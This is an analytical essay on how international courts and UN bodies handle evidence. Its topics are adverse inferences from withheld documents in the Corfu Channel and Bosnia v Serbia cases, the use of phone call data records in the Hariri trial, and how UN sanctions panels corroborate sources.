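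An *adverse inference* is a conclusion that judges draw against a party because it withheld evidence it controls. Suppose a state accuses its neighbour of sending tanks across the border. The neighbour has the tank unit's fuel records and refuses to show them to the court. Judges who draw an adverse inference treat the refusal as evidence that the tanks crossed.

They could instead shift the burden of proof. The neighbour would then have to prove that its tanks did not cross the border, and would lose if neither side could prove its case. *Application of Genocide Convention* (Cançado Trindade, 2015), a dissent in Croatia's genocide case against Serbia, cites rulings in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights put the burden on the accused state because the applicant could hardly obtain the evidence.

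A milder response is for the court to accept indirect evidence more readily. The judges might rely on tracks in a field and a farmer's account of engine noise, because the accusing state cannot inspect the neighbour's barracks. The accusing state must still prove its case, and the neighbour's refusal to hand over documents does not count as evidence.

### The Corfu Channel case

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Two struck mines in Albanian waters, and sailors died. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines there. Britain claimed compensation, and Albania complained that the British navy had violated its sovereignty.

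Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. Its main witness, Lieutenant-Commander Kovacic, said he had seen men load mines onto two Yugoslav ships a few days before the explosions, but he had not seen anyone lay them. The International Court of Justice (1949) found this evidence insufficient for such a grave charge. Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

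The judges held that a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knew of everything that happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control keeps a foreign victim from investigating, they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

The court sent naval experts to the coast. On a moonless night they had a small motor ship sail without lights past a monastery where Albania had kept a lookout post, and observers there saw and heard it. The experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area, and the court found that the minelayers must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore. Albania's behaviour also counted against it. Its guns had fired on British cruisers in May, which showed how closely it watched the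 strait. After the minesweeping, it protested about the British ships but not about the minefield, and it opened no inquiry. The judges found, by eleven votes to five, that Albania had known about the mines and was responsible for failing to warn the ships. Judge Zoričić objected that the court knew neither the date of the minelaying nor the weather that day.

*Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, argues that this approach "had the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof". The approach did put pressure on Albania to explain itself, but Albania did not have to prove that it was unaware of the minelaying. If the experts had found that a lookout could easily have missed the minelayers, Britain would probably have lost.

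Albania argued that the British squadron had come to intimidate it and spy on its defences, and a report by one of the British captains referred to orders called XCU. The court asked for the orders, but Britain withheld them, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about them. Britain's representative said the orders dealt only with what to do if the coastal guns opened fire.

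The judges acknowledged that they could not know what the orders contained, but they declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that went beyond what the ships had done. Neither the two damaged ships nor the cruisers had responded to the explosions with force, so their conduct did not suggest a hostile mission. The judges found, by fourteen votes to two, that the passage on 22 October had not violated Albania's sovereignty. They unanimously condemned the later minesweeping, which Britain had carried out against Albania's wishes.

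So the court treated Albania's silence about the minefield as evidence against it, but drew no such inference from Britain's refusal to disclose its orders. The difference is defensible, because a government that discovers mines in its own waters would normally protest unless it already knew about them, while a navy has obvious reasons to hide even harmless orders.

### The defence council's minutes

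Bosnia's case against Serbia, which began in 1993, raised the question again with more at stake. The court could hold Serbia responsible for committing genocide at Srebrenica only if it connected the Bosnian Serb killers to the government in Belgrade.

The Supreme Defence Council was one of the highest decision-making bodies in wartime Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro. Its minutes could show what Belgrade's leaders had given the Bosnian Serb army, what they knew, and perhaps what they ordered. Zoran Lilić, a former Yugoslav president, testified at the Milošević trial that in 1993 the council decided to formalize its support for Bosnian Serb officers by creating an office in the Yugoslav army called Personnel Centre 30. According to IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* (2007), public portions of the records suggested that Belgrade was still paying such officers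 in 1998.

The ICTY ordered Belgrade to hand over the records in June 2003 under Rule 54bis. Serbia eventually complied, but the tribunal agreed to keep most of them sealed after Serbia cited national security. *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*, a press account on the Catalan website memoria.cat, gives a different motive. Lawyers involved said a team from Belgrade had told prosecutors and judges, in letters and meetings, that it wanted passages removed because they could harm Serbia's defence in the genocide case. A Serbian official had also told IWPR that this was a major concern. These accounts suggest the security claim was at least partly a pretext.

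### Bosnia's request and the court's answer

Bosnia had the public versions, with passages blacked out. On 28 December 2005 it asked the ICJ to call on Serbia to produce several documents, and in January it limited the request, for the time being, to the blacked-out passages. Under Article 49 of the court's statute, the judges may call for documents and must take "formal note" of any refusal, but the article does not specify what follows from that note.

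On 2 February 2006, less than four weeks before the hearings, the court decided not to ask for the documents "at this stage" but reserved the right to do so later. Bosnia tried again during the hearings, arguing that Serbia should not be allowed to answer quotations from the censored records unless Serbia gave Bosnia and the judges complete copies. Serbia's representative said that the council had classified the documents as a military secret and that the government had since declared them a matter of national security.

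Bosnia also wanted the judges to reverse the burden of proof, especially on whether Serbia was responsible for the killers' acts. The International Court of Justice (2007) kept to the ordinary rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. It noted that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the ICTY's public files, and had made ample use of it. For example, the British general Sir Richard Dannatt drew on those files when he testified about Belgrade's relationship with the Bosnian Serbs. As for an adverse inference, the judges wrote only that they had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that they might be free to draw their own conclusions. They didn't say whether they agreed, and they drew no conclusion from the missing passages.

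The gap mattered more because the judges required "fully conclusive" evidence of Serbia's responsibility as well as of the genocide itself. Bosnia had wanted them to use the balance of probabilities. They found that the Srebrenica massacre was genocide, but not that Serbia had committed it. According to the International Court of Justice's *The Court affirms that it has jurisdiction to deal with the case* (2007), they did find that Serbia had broken its duties to prevent the genocide and to cooperate with the ICTY.

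The court's answer about the ICTY files is weak. Serbia had persuaded the tribunal to seal the passages that Bosnia was missing, so the size of the public collection could not make up for them. According to IWPR, Serbia was the only party outside the tribunal that could get them unsealed. Bosnia's only realistic chance of seeing them was therefore for the ICJ to request them from Serbia.

### The vice-president's dissent

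The court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, thought the evidence of Serbia's involvement was "massive and compelling". *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007) begins its criticism of the court's method with the minutes, which the court had the power to request but did not. Al-Khasawneh thought it reasonable to expect them to shed light on the two central questions, intent and Serbia's responsibility for the killers, and he called the court's explanation for not requesting them "worse than its failure to act".

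He also pointed out that Article 49 requires the court to take formal note of a refusal, whereas the majority had noted only Bosnia's suggestion. He would have expected the refusal either to shift the burden of proof or to make the court more willing to rely on inference. In his view, common sense, fairness and the court's past practice all called for this, and he quoted the *Corfu Channel* passage on liberal inference.

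That precedent supports only part of his argument. The 1949 judges said that territorial control does not shift the burden of proof, and they drew no inference from Britain's refusal to produce its orders. Their reason for accepting indirect evidence does fit Bosnia's position, since Serbia controlled the archive as completely as Albania had controlled its coast. His argument also faces a procedural difficulty, because Serbia had refused to give the documents to Bosnia but the court itself never called for them under Article 49.

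Al-Khasawneh's dissent also objected to the majority's test, which was whether Serbia had "effective control" over the operations in which the killings took place. He thought this too demanding when a state and an armed group share a criminal purpose, because it would let the state commit crimes through the group without answering for them. He preferred the ICTY's test of "overall control", which a state can meet even if the armed group chooses its own tactics within a common strategy.

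He would also have inferred genocidal intent from the pattern of mass killing across Bosnia. The majority had reasoned that the Bosnian Serbs could have reached their goals by driving people out. He answered that this did not explain why they had also killed so many.

Finally, Al-Khasawneh thought the known facts proved Serbia's responsibility for Srebrenica even without the minutes. Milošević and General Mladić had met the European negotiator Carl Bildt together during the takeover of the town and the massacre. Belgrade had handled Mladić's promotion. General Clark had testified that Milošević admitted warning Mladić beforehand. Bosnian Serb police documents described the Scorpions, a paramilitary unit filmed executing six Muslim prisoners, as part of Serbia's interior ministry. Serbia disputed these documents, which were copies of intercepted messages, and the majority did not treat the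 unit as an organ of the Serbian state.

### Would the full minutes have changed the result?

A book published in Montenegro later in 2007 contained extracts from the transcripts. The researcher Edina Bećirević, writing for IWPR, saw hints in them that the court might have been wrong. Balkan Witness, a website that collects reporting on the Yugoslav wars, lists her article alongside a call by academics for Serbia to release everything. It also lists an article claiming that redacted documents confirm Serbia's direct control of the Bosnian Serb army and political leadership. The Serbian website Peščanik argued that proof of such control would have prevented the court from clearing Serbia, and reported that many people believed the minutes contained that proof.

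Supporters of this view also cite a June 2004 ruling in the Milošević trial, in which judges who had access to the sealed records refused to dismiss the genocide charges against him. They found enough evidence for a court to conclude that genocide had occurred in seven places, including Srebrenica, and that he had taken part in a plan to destroy part of the Bosnian Muslim population.

But such a ruling, made halfway through a trial, decides only whether a court *could* convict if it believed the prosecution's evidence. The ICJ gave such rulings no weight. It pointed to the trial of the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik, whose judges let a genocide charge go forward in 2005 and acquitted him of it a year later. Milošević died before his judges reached a verdict.

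The known extracts also fall short of what the majority required. The evidence on salaries and promotions shows that the Bosnian Serb army depended on Belgrade, but not that Belgrade directed the killings at Srebrenica, and Bosnia had already given the court the public portions about such support. The same pages would have counted for much more under Al-Khasawneh's preferred test. To change the majority's mind, the hidden passages would probably have had to record an instruction about the operation, or at least show that Belgrade knew of the planned killings while it was still helping the killers. The extracts give good reason to think the court should have looked at the hidden passages, but do not establish that it would have found either.

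### The conviction of Florence Hartmann

Florence Hartmann, a French journalist, had been a spokesperson for the ICTY's prosecutor. In a 2007 book and a 2008 article, she described two confidential decisions in which the tribunal's appeals judges had protected the council's records. According to the news agency SENSE, she wrote that the judges had done so to protect Serbia's "vital national interests" while Bosnia's case was pending.

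The tribunal began investigating Hartmann two days after the article appeared. On 14 September 2009 it convicted her of contempt of court for knowingly breaking its orders and fined her 7,000 euros, according to the ICTY's *Florence Hartmann Guilty of Contempt of Tribunal* (2009). Her lawyer, Karim Khan, had argued that journalists must be able to watch over judges as well as governments. IWPR's *Hartmann to Appeal Contempt Conviction* reports that the defence also said she believed the tribunal had failed in its duty to help victims seek compensation.

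The judges worried that disclosures like hers could deter states from cooperating, according to UN News' *UN’s Balkan war crimes tribunal upholds contempt conviction against ex-staffer* (2011). Appeals judges upheld the conviction in July 2011. The tribunal ordered her arrest that November after a dispute over whether she had paid the fine or only deposited the money, SENSE reported.

The charge concerned the contents, effect and confidentiality of the two decisions. A state that hands over documents under seal needs to know that the court will enforce the seal, but the public also had an interest in knowing why judges had sealed records that another court might need. The tribunal could have published its legal reasons without revealing military secrets, much as the ICTY had published the 2002 ruling on Rule 70 with the government's name removed.

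### When a refusal is evidence

The case for an adverse inference depends on a chain of premises:

1. The party has the document and knows what it contains.
2. The document bears on the disputed fact.
3. The party would produce the document if it were helpful or harmless.
4. The party has not produced it, so the document probably harms its case.
5. The harm concerns the disputed fact, and is serious enough to help prove it.

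Bosnia could easily establish the first two premises. Serbia had the minutes, and decisions about the Bosnian Serb army bore directly on Serbia's responsibility. The third premise is the weakest, because a government may have other reasons to keep a document secret even if it wouldn't hurt its case. Britain's orders might have revealed how its ships would fight. Minutes may expose an informant, an ally's intelligence or an embarrassing quarrel between ministers. Some governments refuse all such requests so that no single refusal reveals anything about the document.

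A refusal to produce a document is stronger evidence that it is incriminating if the government would rarely withhold a harmless one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge thinks a document is equally likely to be incriminating or harmless, and expects the government to withhold an incriminating one 90 percent of the time. If the government would withhold a harmless one only 30 percent of the time, a refusal raises the probability that the document is incriminating from 50 to 75 percent, which is still far from conclusive. If it would withhold a harmless one 80 percent of the time, the probability rises only to about 53 percent.

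The accounts of Serbia's motives strengthen the third premise in Bosnia's case. If officials said they wanted passages hidden because of the lawsuit, national security was not their only reason. The fifth premise remains doubtful. The passages might have shown a secret payroll, which Serbia would have wanted to hide from the ICJ, without showing that Serbia had any part in the massacre. The court could reasonably have inferred that Belgrade supported the Bosnian Serb army more heavily than it admitted, but not that it ordered the killings.

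Defenders of adverse inference reply that if a refusal carries no penalty, a guilty government will always refuse. This is a strong argument for giving a refusal some weight, but how much should depend on what else the government offers. A state's claim to be protecting a real secret is much more credible if it shows judges the original in private or has an independent person confirm a summary, and weaker if it refuses every such arrangement. The ICJ had no established way to read a document without showing it to the other side, so Serbia could plausibly have said that handing over the records meant giving its military secrets to Bosnia. But Serbia had already let the ICTY's judges read the records under seal, and the ICJ could at least have asked for a similar arrangement.

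## Raw data from a state that others can test

Serbia withheld the defence council's minutes from Bosnia, and the ICJ had to decide without them. Investigators of the Hariri bombing instead had too much data, because they held records of every mobile phone call and text message in Lebanon between 2003 and 2010.

A government that wants to help an investigation can hand over its conclusion, such as a letter from its intelligence service naming the man who led the bombers. Judges have little means of checking the letter. If the government instead hands over the phone records that led the service to that man, analysts for both sides can examine them, and the defence may find a call that points to someone else.

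### What the phone companies recorded

A *call data record* is the entry that a phone company's system creates for each call or text. According to a Special Tribunal for Lebanon (2015) ruling in the Hariri case, each record gives the two phone numbers, the date, the time, the length of the call, a number that identifies the handset, and the cell sectors that the phone used at the start and end of the call. A sector is the area that one antenna on a mast covers, so the record places a phone in a neighbourhood or a stretch of countryside, not at an address. The record doesn't include what the callers said. The prosecution had the content of some text messages separately.

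Three Lebanese companies, Ogero, MTC and Alfa, created and stored the records to bill their customers. In April 2005, the Security Council set up a commission to help Lebanon investigate the bombing. The commission obtained some of the records, and the tribunal's prosecutor later obtained more. Some came directly from the companies and others through the Lebanese authorities. The prosecution then picked out the phones that interested it and listed their calls in what it named call sequence tables.

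### From a list of calls to a suspect

The Lebanese website The961 gives a simplified account of how Wissam Eid, a Lebanese investigator, found the first suspicious phones. He collected the companies' records, looked for phones that had connected to masts around the bomb site, and ruled out the phones of the people who had died. This led him to a group that investigators later called the red network.

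The prosecution eventually presented five groups of phones: red, green, blue, yellow and purple. It described four of them as closed networks, meaning that the phones in each group called one another and hardly anyone else. People ordinarily also call relatives and businesses. Such a closed pattern suggests that the users organized the phones for a purpose, but it doesn't identify the users.

The prosecution relied heavily on *co-location* to attribute phones to people. According to The Daily Star's *STL* (2017), a court report in a Beirut newspaper, the term meant that several phones attributed to one person had made calls from the same area within a short time. If one of them is a man's ordinary phone, the others may be his too.

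Suppose, as an invented example, that a secret phone makes calls on five evenings from five parts of Beirut, and each time a dentist's personal phone connects to the same mast within half an hour. Assume that on any one evening, one phone in twenty would be in the right area by chance. After three evenings, about 125 phones out of a million would still match by chance, so the dentist's matches may be a coincidence. After five evenings, fewer than one phone in a million would be expected to match by chance.

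But this calculation treats each match as independent of the others. The dentist's wife or driver may have gone to all five places with him, and either could have carried the secret phone. A single contrary record can also outweigh all five matches. If the dentist's phone makes a call from Tripoli, in the north of the country, ten minutes after the secret phone makes one from Beirut, one person could not have made both calls.

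The prosecution had other ways to identify phone users. According to another ruling by the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, it traced the people a phone had called, because a phone that often calls a man's relatives and colleagues is probably his. WorldCourts, an online collection of rulings, lists a November 2016 decision admitting documents about a suspect's BMW and mobile numbers.

Analysts can also infer too much from the mast a phone connected to. At a hearing reported by Lebanon's National News Agency, a prosecution lawyer described two phones connecting to the same mast in Chiyah, a Beirut suburb, after which the calls between them stopped. "We conclude that the two were heading to meet each other," the lawyer said. The records show the mast and the times, but the meeting is an inference. The users could have finished their conversation and gone separate ways.

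Defence lawyers also drew inferences from masts. They pointed out that a different group of men had lived near Minieh, in northern Lebanon, where someone had first activated the red phones. A prosecution witness replied that a rural mast covers a wide area, so the phones need not have been close to the men's home. Both sides could argue this way because both had the records.

### The challenge to the mass transfer

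Investigators had collected the phone records of a whole country without a judge's authorization. Lawyers for Hussein Hassan Oneissi, one of the five men then on trial, argued that this violated the right to privacy, since most of the people affected were not suspected of anything. They wanted the judges to exclude the tables under a rule against evidence obtained in breach of human rights.

The trial judges rejected the challenge on 6 May 2015. They held that the Security Council resolutions creating the commission and the tribunal gave investigators enough authority. Requiring permission from Lebanese judges would have undermined the investigators' independence. No international judge could have given the commission permission in its early years, because the tribunal did not exist until March 2009.

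The appeals judges upheld this ruling on 28 July. They saw "a compelling case" that privacy protects call data records, which can reveal a person's habits, movements and friendships. They thought a judge's prior permission would normally be desirable but regarded it as only one possible safeguard. In this case, the companies had collected the records for billing, the investigators wanted to use them to solve past crimes, and only people working on the tribunal's cases could use them.

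Judge Ralph Riachy agreed with the result but not with the reasons. He cited a 1959 Lebanese decree that requires a written judicial warrant for a report on someone's telephone calls. He argued that the transfer was illegal if privacy covered the records, but concluded that privacy did not cover them here because the prosecution was interested only in the phones of the alleged attackers. This is hard to accept, since investigators found those phones by searching through everyone else's records.

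Judge David Baragwanath dissented and would have sent the question back to the trial judges. Nobody had explained to the appeals judges why investigators took seven and a half years of records rather than making a narrower request, or how they had searched them.

His question was fair, but a narrower request would have made the evidence harder to test. If investigators had collected only the suspects' calls, the defence could not have looked for a second group of phones near the bomb site, or counted how many innocent people's phones matched the same pattern. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Prosecutor v Ayyash et al* (2018) describes one way the defence used other people's records. Lawyers for Assad Hassan Sabra questioned Ghassan Ben-Jeddo, who ran Al Jazeera's Beirut office in 2005, and had him comment on a table of the calls and texts on his mobile on the day of the attack.

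### The verdicts

Presiding judge David Re said there would have been no case against the four remaining accused without the phone data, according to the news site Naharnet. The fifth, Mustafa Badreddine, had died in 2016. The judges heard evidence from 297 witnesses and gave their judgment on 18 August 2020.

The judges convicted Salim Jamil Ayyash. According to Reuters (2020), they were satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that he had used a mobile phone that prosecutors had identified as critical to the attack. He received five concurrent life sentences.

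They acquitted Oneissi, Sabra and Hassan Habib Merhi. The prosecution had accused them of arranging a false claim of responsibility, which reached Al Jazeera as a video with a letter attached. The case against Oneissi was mostly phone records showing calls from a mobile that the prosecution said was his, its contacts with the other two men, and its location at important moments. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon had noted this reliance on phone records when he asked for an acquittal halfway through the trial.

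An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, reported that the judges called the telecommunications data "completely circumstantial" and "too remote". It added that there were no recordings of conversations, and little or no proof of who was holding a phone during any given call. The judges also thought that the three men could have helped with the false claim without knowing it was connected to an assassination.

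Better co-location evidence might have settled who held the phones, but it could not have shown what the men knew. A call record can show that two people spoke for three minutes on the morning of a bombing. Without a record of what they said, judges have to infer the subject from the timing of the call and what the callers did next.

On 10 March 2022, five appeals judges at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon reversed two of the acquittals and convicted Merhi and Oneissi (*Appeal Judgment*, 2022). Sabra's acquittal stood. The trial and appeals judges had access to the same records but disagreed about what they proved. With the records, the appeals judges could examine the reasoning from the calls to the verdict, which they could not have done if the prosecution had relied on a letter from an intelligence service.

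The defence could only partly test the data, because the tribunal tried all four men in their absence. Just Security's *Special Tribunal for Lebanon Is Set to Issue Historic Ruling* noted before the verdict that their lawyers presumably worked without instructions from them. A lawyer could check whether a phone had connected to a certain mast, but could not ask Oneissi where he had been that evening or whether he had lent the phone to someone. The three convicted men were still at large when the tribunal closed in December 2023, according to UN News' *Justice served* (2023).

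### Who collected the records, and whether any are missing

A state that hands over raw data can still mislead. It might delete its own agents' calls, insert a call that never happened, or supply only the months that support its theory. The defence could then test every record it received and reach the wrong conclusion.

The 2015 rulings left this question open. The trial judges postponed their decision on admitting the tables until the prosecution had called at least one witness to explain how the companies collected, retrieved and stored the records, and how the prosecution made the tables from them. The appeals judges confirmed that the defence could still challenge any of this.

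The origin of the records favoured the prosecution. The companies recorded the calls of early 2005 before anyone was investigating the bombing, and they had a commercial reason to be accurate, because customers dispute bills for calls they did not make. But someone had to extract the records later, when the investigation was public and powerful people had an interest in its outcome. Evidence that a billing system works well does not prove that the prosecutor received a complete copy of its records.

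Investigators can check for gaps in call records by comparing sources. If a customer of one phone company calls a customer of another, both companies may have a record, and a call that appears in only one set needs an explanation. Phone owners can also say whether they remember the calls listed for them. These checks work best when whoever might have altered one source had no control over the other.

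Even a complete set of Lebanese mobile records leaves out in-person conversations and satellite phone calls. Two suspects may have met every day even if the records show no contact between their phones.

### Rules for material the defence could not see

The tribunal could show the phone records to the defence because the records did not reveal how any intelligence service worked. A foreign government's recording of the same calls would have been far more sensitive. The judges expected to need such material in a terrorism case, so they wrote Rules 117 to 119 to handle it, drawing on the ICTY's Rule 70. The president's memorandum on the *Rules of Procedure and Evidence* explains how these rules worked in June 2009.

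Under Rule 117, the pre-trial judge, who does not take part in the verdict, can let the prosecutor withhold information if disclosing it could harm the security interests of a state or an international body. The judge can require counterbalancing measures, such as a summary.

Rules 118 and 119 apply if the provider also gave the information in confidence. If the provider consents, the prosecutor can use the information in court, with protections for the provider much like those in Rule 70. If the provider refuses and the prosecutor has a duty to disclose the information, the prosecutor must go to the pre-trial judge, but may not show the judge the original or reveal anything about its origin. The prosecutor describes the efforts made to get consent, explains why the information is exculpatory, if it is, and proposes counterbalancing measures. The judge can then order measures, which may include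 changing the indictment or withdrawing charges.

A serious weakness of this procedure is that the judge has to choose a substitute for a document he has not read. The ICC's appeals judges had rejected that approach in the Lubanga case five months before the Lebanon tribunal adopted its rules.

Its alternative was a *special counsel*, whom the tribunal's president could appoint from a confidential list of people acceptable to the provider. The special counsel could read material that the judge and the defence could not, then advise the judge on the best measures. If a foreign service had told the prosecutor that a second team was following Hariri's convoy, for example, the special counsel might have recommended that the prosecutor admit this fact without naming the service. The defence could then have argued that the second team carried out the attack.

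A special counsel gives the judge a source of advice other than the prosecutor, but does not represent the accused, and the provider has approved the candidates in advance. A defence lawyer might notice that the second team's route matched a phone in the records, but a special counsel who had not worked on the defence case could easily miss it.

The trial judges receive a report on the procedure that does not describe the secret material, and they must take the absence of that material into account when they decide whether guilt is proved. This gives the prosecutor a reason to keep negotiating with the provider, but the judges have to weigh the absence without knowing what the material contains.

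The rules also allowed for intelligence officials who would testify only if they stayed anonymous. Such a witness would appear before only the pre-trial judge, who would pass on written questions from the parties. The judges could not base a conviction solely or to a decisive extent on an anonymous statement.

It is unclear whether the tribunal ever appointed a special counsel or withheld material under Rules 117 to 119. The pre-trial judge would have heard any request in private, so there may have been requests even though there are no well-known public rulings.

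## How UN panels of experts source and corroborate their findings

People accused in a UN sanctions report usually see only a paragraph of text and a footnote, whereas defence lawyers at the Lebanon tribunal could search the phone records themselves. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2024), for example, cites "Confidential sources (Libyan officials)" for several claims. The experts know who these officials are, but readers have to trust that the experts checked what the officials told them.

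### Who the experts are and what they can ask for

The Security Council sets up panels because the diplomats on a sanctions committee often lack the expertise to trace an aircraft or a shipment of gold. *Due Process of Law in the Fact-Finding Work* (Ricart, 2008) dates the first such body to 1995, when the Council wanted to know who was breaking the arms embargo on Rwanda.

The Secretary-General appoints the members, and the Security Council renews the panel for short periods. The Council extended the UN Group of Experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 30 June 2025, but the Secretary-General did not appoint its five members until 29 August, and the post of humanitarian expert was still empty at the end of the year. According to its *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025), the group stopped investigating on 10 November, after one week-long visit to the country. The group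 must also discuss each report with the sanctions committee before giving it to the UN Security Council, which repeated this requirement in 2026.

A panel can accuse states outside the conflict zone, but it cannot compel them to hand over documents. *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (Lester, 2026) lists Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye as the states that the Libya panel found in breach of the arms embargo. When the Security Council renewed the mandate of the Congo group of experts in 2026, it "called on" states to provide access to people, documents and sites, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2825 (2026), Security Council Extends Sanctions Regime* (2026). Armed groups can also refuse access. AFC/M23, a rebel movement that controls the Congolese city of Goma with Rwandan support, has kept the experts out of its territory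 since January 2025, and they think they have probably underreported violations there as a result.

### The panels on Angola and Congo

In March 2000 a ten-member panel reported on who was supplying UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement under sanctions. It named the serving presidents of Burkina Faso and Togo among those responsible. The panel said it had used only information that more than one trusted source confirmed. For political leaders, it required direct evidence supported by at least two other credible sources.

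This rule was demanding, but Ricart collects several criticisms of how the panel applied it. Much of the evidence came from videotaped interviews with UNITA defectors. Two defectors from the same headquarters may have heard the same rumour there, and both may want to please the government that has taken them in. Human Rights Watch complained that the panel had not arranged a full transcript of more than 15 hours of these interviews and had not used an analyst whom Interpol had offered.

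Alex Vines, who had served on a similar panel on Liberia, added that the experts left Zambia out because they feared giving Angola a pretext to invade. Critics also thought the panel was partisan because it did not report on corrupt Angolan officials who had helped UNITA. A rule about the number of sources cannot prevent this kind of bias, because readers will get a false picture if the experts leave out some of the culprits, even if each printed accusation has three good sources.

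The monitoring mechanism that succeeded the panel annexed more documents and promised to put allegations to the people concerned. But Ricart found no answers from the people the mechanism accused of flying supplies to UNITA.

A separate panel investigated the plunder of Congo's minerals. In October 2002 it named about 160 individuals, companies and states and recommended travel bans and financial restrictions for some of them. It said it had worked to "a reasonable standard of proof", but it annexed no supporting documents for most of its findings. Uganda accused it of relying on hearsay, and others threatened to sue.

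The Council responded in January 2003 by inviting everyone named to reply and asking the panel to show them, on request, the information linking them to the plunder. The panel held meetings in Nairobi in March, and the UN published 58 reactions in June. The panel took some companies off its lists after they agreed to change how they operated, but it warned that their removal did not invalidate its earlier findings.

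The panel's chairman said it had aimed to show how plunder fuelled the war, not to blame anyone. This is a weak defence, because the panel had asked the Council to freeze the assets of people it named. Ricart argues that such work resembles a court's closely enough to need procedural protections, which should come from human rights law and the practice of commissions of inquiry.

### The standards of 2006

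By then the Council had a working group on sanctions, created in 2000 under pressure from its elected members. The group failed to agree for more than five years, largely because of the positions of some permanent members, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions Implementation* (2007). In 2006 the group adopted a report, S/2006/997, with standards for how panels should gather and present evidence.

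Suppose a panel hears that a cargo plane has delivered rifles to a rebel airstrip. Under the 2006 standards, it should look first for verified documents, such as the flight plan, and for things its own experts can observe, such as crates at the airstrip. It should identify its sources where it can. If a mechanic will talk only in confidence, the experts should check his story against sources unconnected to him. The panel should explain its method in the report.

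If a government supplies intelligence about the flight, the panel should describe the source as "official but confidential". Readers then know that a state made the claim, but not which state. The omission matters if the airline belongs to a neighbouring country, because a government hostile to that country has a motive to accuse the airline, while a distant government may not.

Finally, the panel should give the airline a *right of reply*, the chance for an accused state, company or person to see and answer an allegation before publication. The panel sets a deadline so that the airline cannot hold up the report by staying silent. A reply may correct a mistake, for instance by showing that the airline had sold the plane a month before the flight. But to answer properly, the airline needs to know the date and place, and if only one mechanic was on duty that night, those details will identify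 him. The Congo panel struggled to keep its sources safe and recommended a witness protection programme for later panels.

None of these standards is binding. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1732 (2006)* "takes note with interest" of the working group's methods and asks the Council's subsidiary bodies to take note too. Security Council Report interpreted this as tacit approval. According to the *Compendium*, some panel members who took part in the 2015 sanctions review called the working group's 2006 report useful guidance. Panels still cite the report as their standard, but an accused company cannot have a finding struck out because the experts ignored it.

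### What recent panels require

The UN Group of Experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo calls its approach triangulation, which means checking a claim against different sources and kinds of evidence. It asks for "multiple, independent, and credible sources" but does not say how many. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two experts attend each conversation, take notes, and check the relevant documents or images independently of each other.

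The old Angola panel's rule was more precise, but requiring a fixed number of sources can mislead. Two satellite images and a signed contract may prove more than six villagers who heard about a delivery from the same priest. However, outsiders cannot tell when the experts have broken a flexible rule.

The group also gives priority to sources who took part in events or saw them, authenticates documents, and systematically searches for exculpatory information. This search partly addresses the complaint against the Angola panel, because experts who look only for confirming evidence will usually find some.

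The Congo group says it applies a "high evidentiary threshold" to specific incidents, but does not name a standard such as the balance of probabilities. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya claims "the highest achievable standard of proof", which describes the experts' effort rather than their certainty. Meeting that standard may bring them close to certainty in a port where they can inspect the ship and its papers, but may take only two telephone interviews in a town they cannot enter. Readers would learn more if a panel stated its confidence in each finding.

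Panels also differ in how they describe sources. The Libya panel often gives the source's role. For example, it reported that the chairman of a state electricity company used to boast that his ties to militia commanders let him act with impunity. The footnote cites Libyan officials and members of armed groups. They may well have heard him boast, but some may be his rivals, and readers cannot tell how many sources there were. The Congo group is sometimes more secretive than it needs to be, as when it says that a confidential intelligence source supplied a press release from the Congolese army.

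The *Thirty-sixth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025) takes a third approach. The team, which serves the UN committee on ISIL and Al-Qaida and gets much of its material from governments, attributes disputed claims to unnamed states and shows where they disagree. For example, the team printed two names for the leader of Lakurawa, an armed group in Niger and Nigeria, because two states had each named a different man. Elsewhere, a footnote says that one of the team's experts "contextualizes the changes imposed in this paragraph", without explaining who imposed them.

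The Libya panel says that it adhered to its standards on the right of reply. It also hears from people after publication. In February 2024, the forces that control eastern Libya gave it a 556-page response, in eight volumes, to its previous report, and the panel offered to explain its methods and particular findings. The Congo group annexed to its report AFC/M23's answers to allegations of pillage and environmental damage at a gold mine. Annexing an answer lets readers judge it for themselves, but the experts can only annex answers they receive before they finish writing.

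### How one accusation reached print

In paragraph 22 of its 2025 report, the Congo group accuses AFC/M23 of rounding up men and boys and forcing them to join its army. The published text does not identify the first tip, but it shows most of the later steps.

The group had described forced recruitment in an earlier report. During 2025 the Congolese government, human rights activists, aid workers and researchers publicly accused AFC/M23 of continuing it. The experts had to test this allegation without being able to visit Goma or other areas under AFC/M23's control.

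The experts interviewed former recruits instead. Before the group remotely interviews someone it has never met, it verifies the person's identity. A former recruit can describe his own capture, but he may also have a reason to lie, because he is safer if the authorities believe the rebels forced him to fight.

The experts therefore compared the interviews with photographs and videos they had verified, and with information from UN staff, aid organizations, the Congolese army, intelligence sources and people inside AFC/M23. The army was fighting AFC/M23 and had an obvious interest in accusing it. An insider who admits the practice is more persuasive, because the admission harms his own side.

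The group gave its report to the sanctions committee on 24 November. The committee discussed it on 30 December, and the experts sent it to the Council the same day. The accusation is four sentences long. Three footnotes list the types of source, and an annex gives examples, including a search operation on 26 May.

In the next paragraph, the group reports AFC/M23's claims to have trained 7,437 "commandos" by mid-September and another 9,350 by 1 October. The group adds that it could not independently confirm the claims. The warning is sensible because an army at war may exaggerate its strength.

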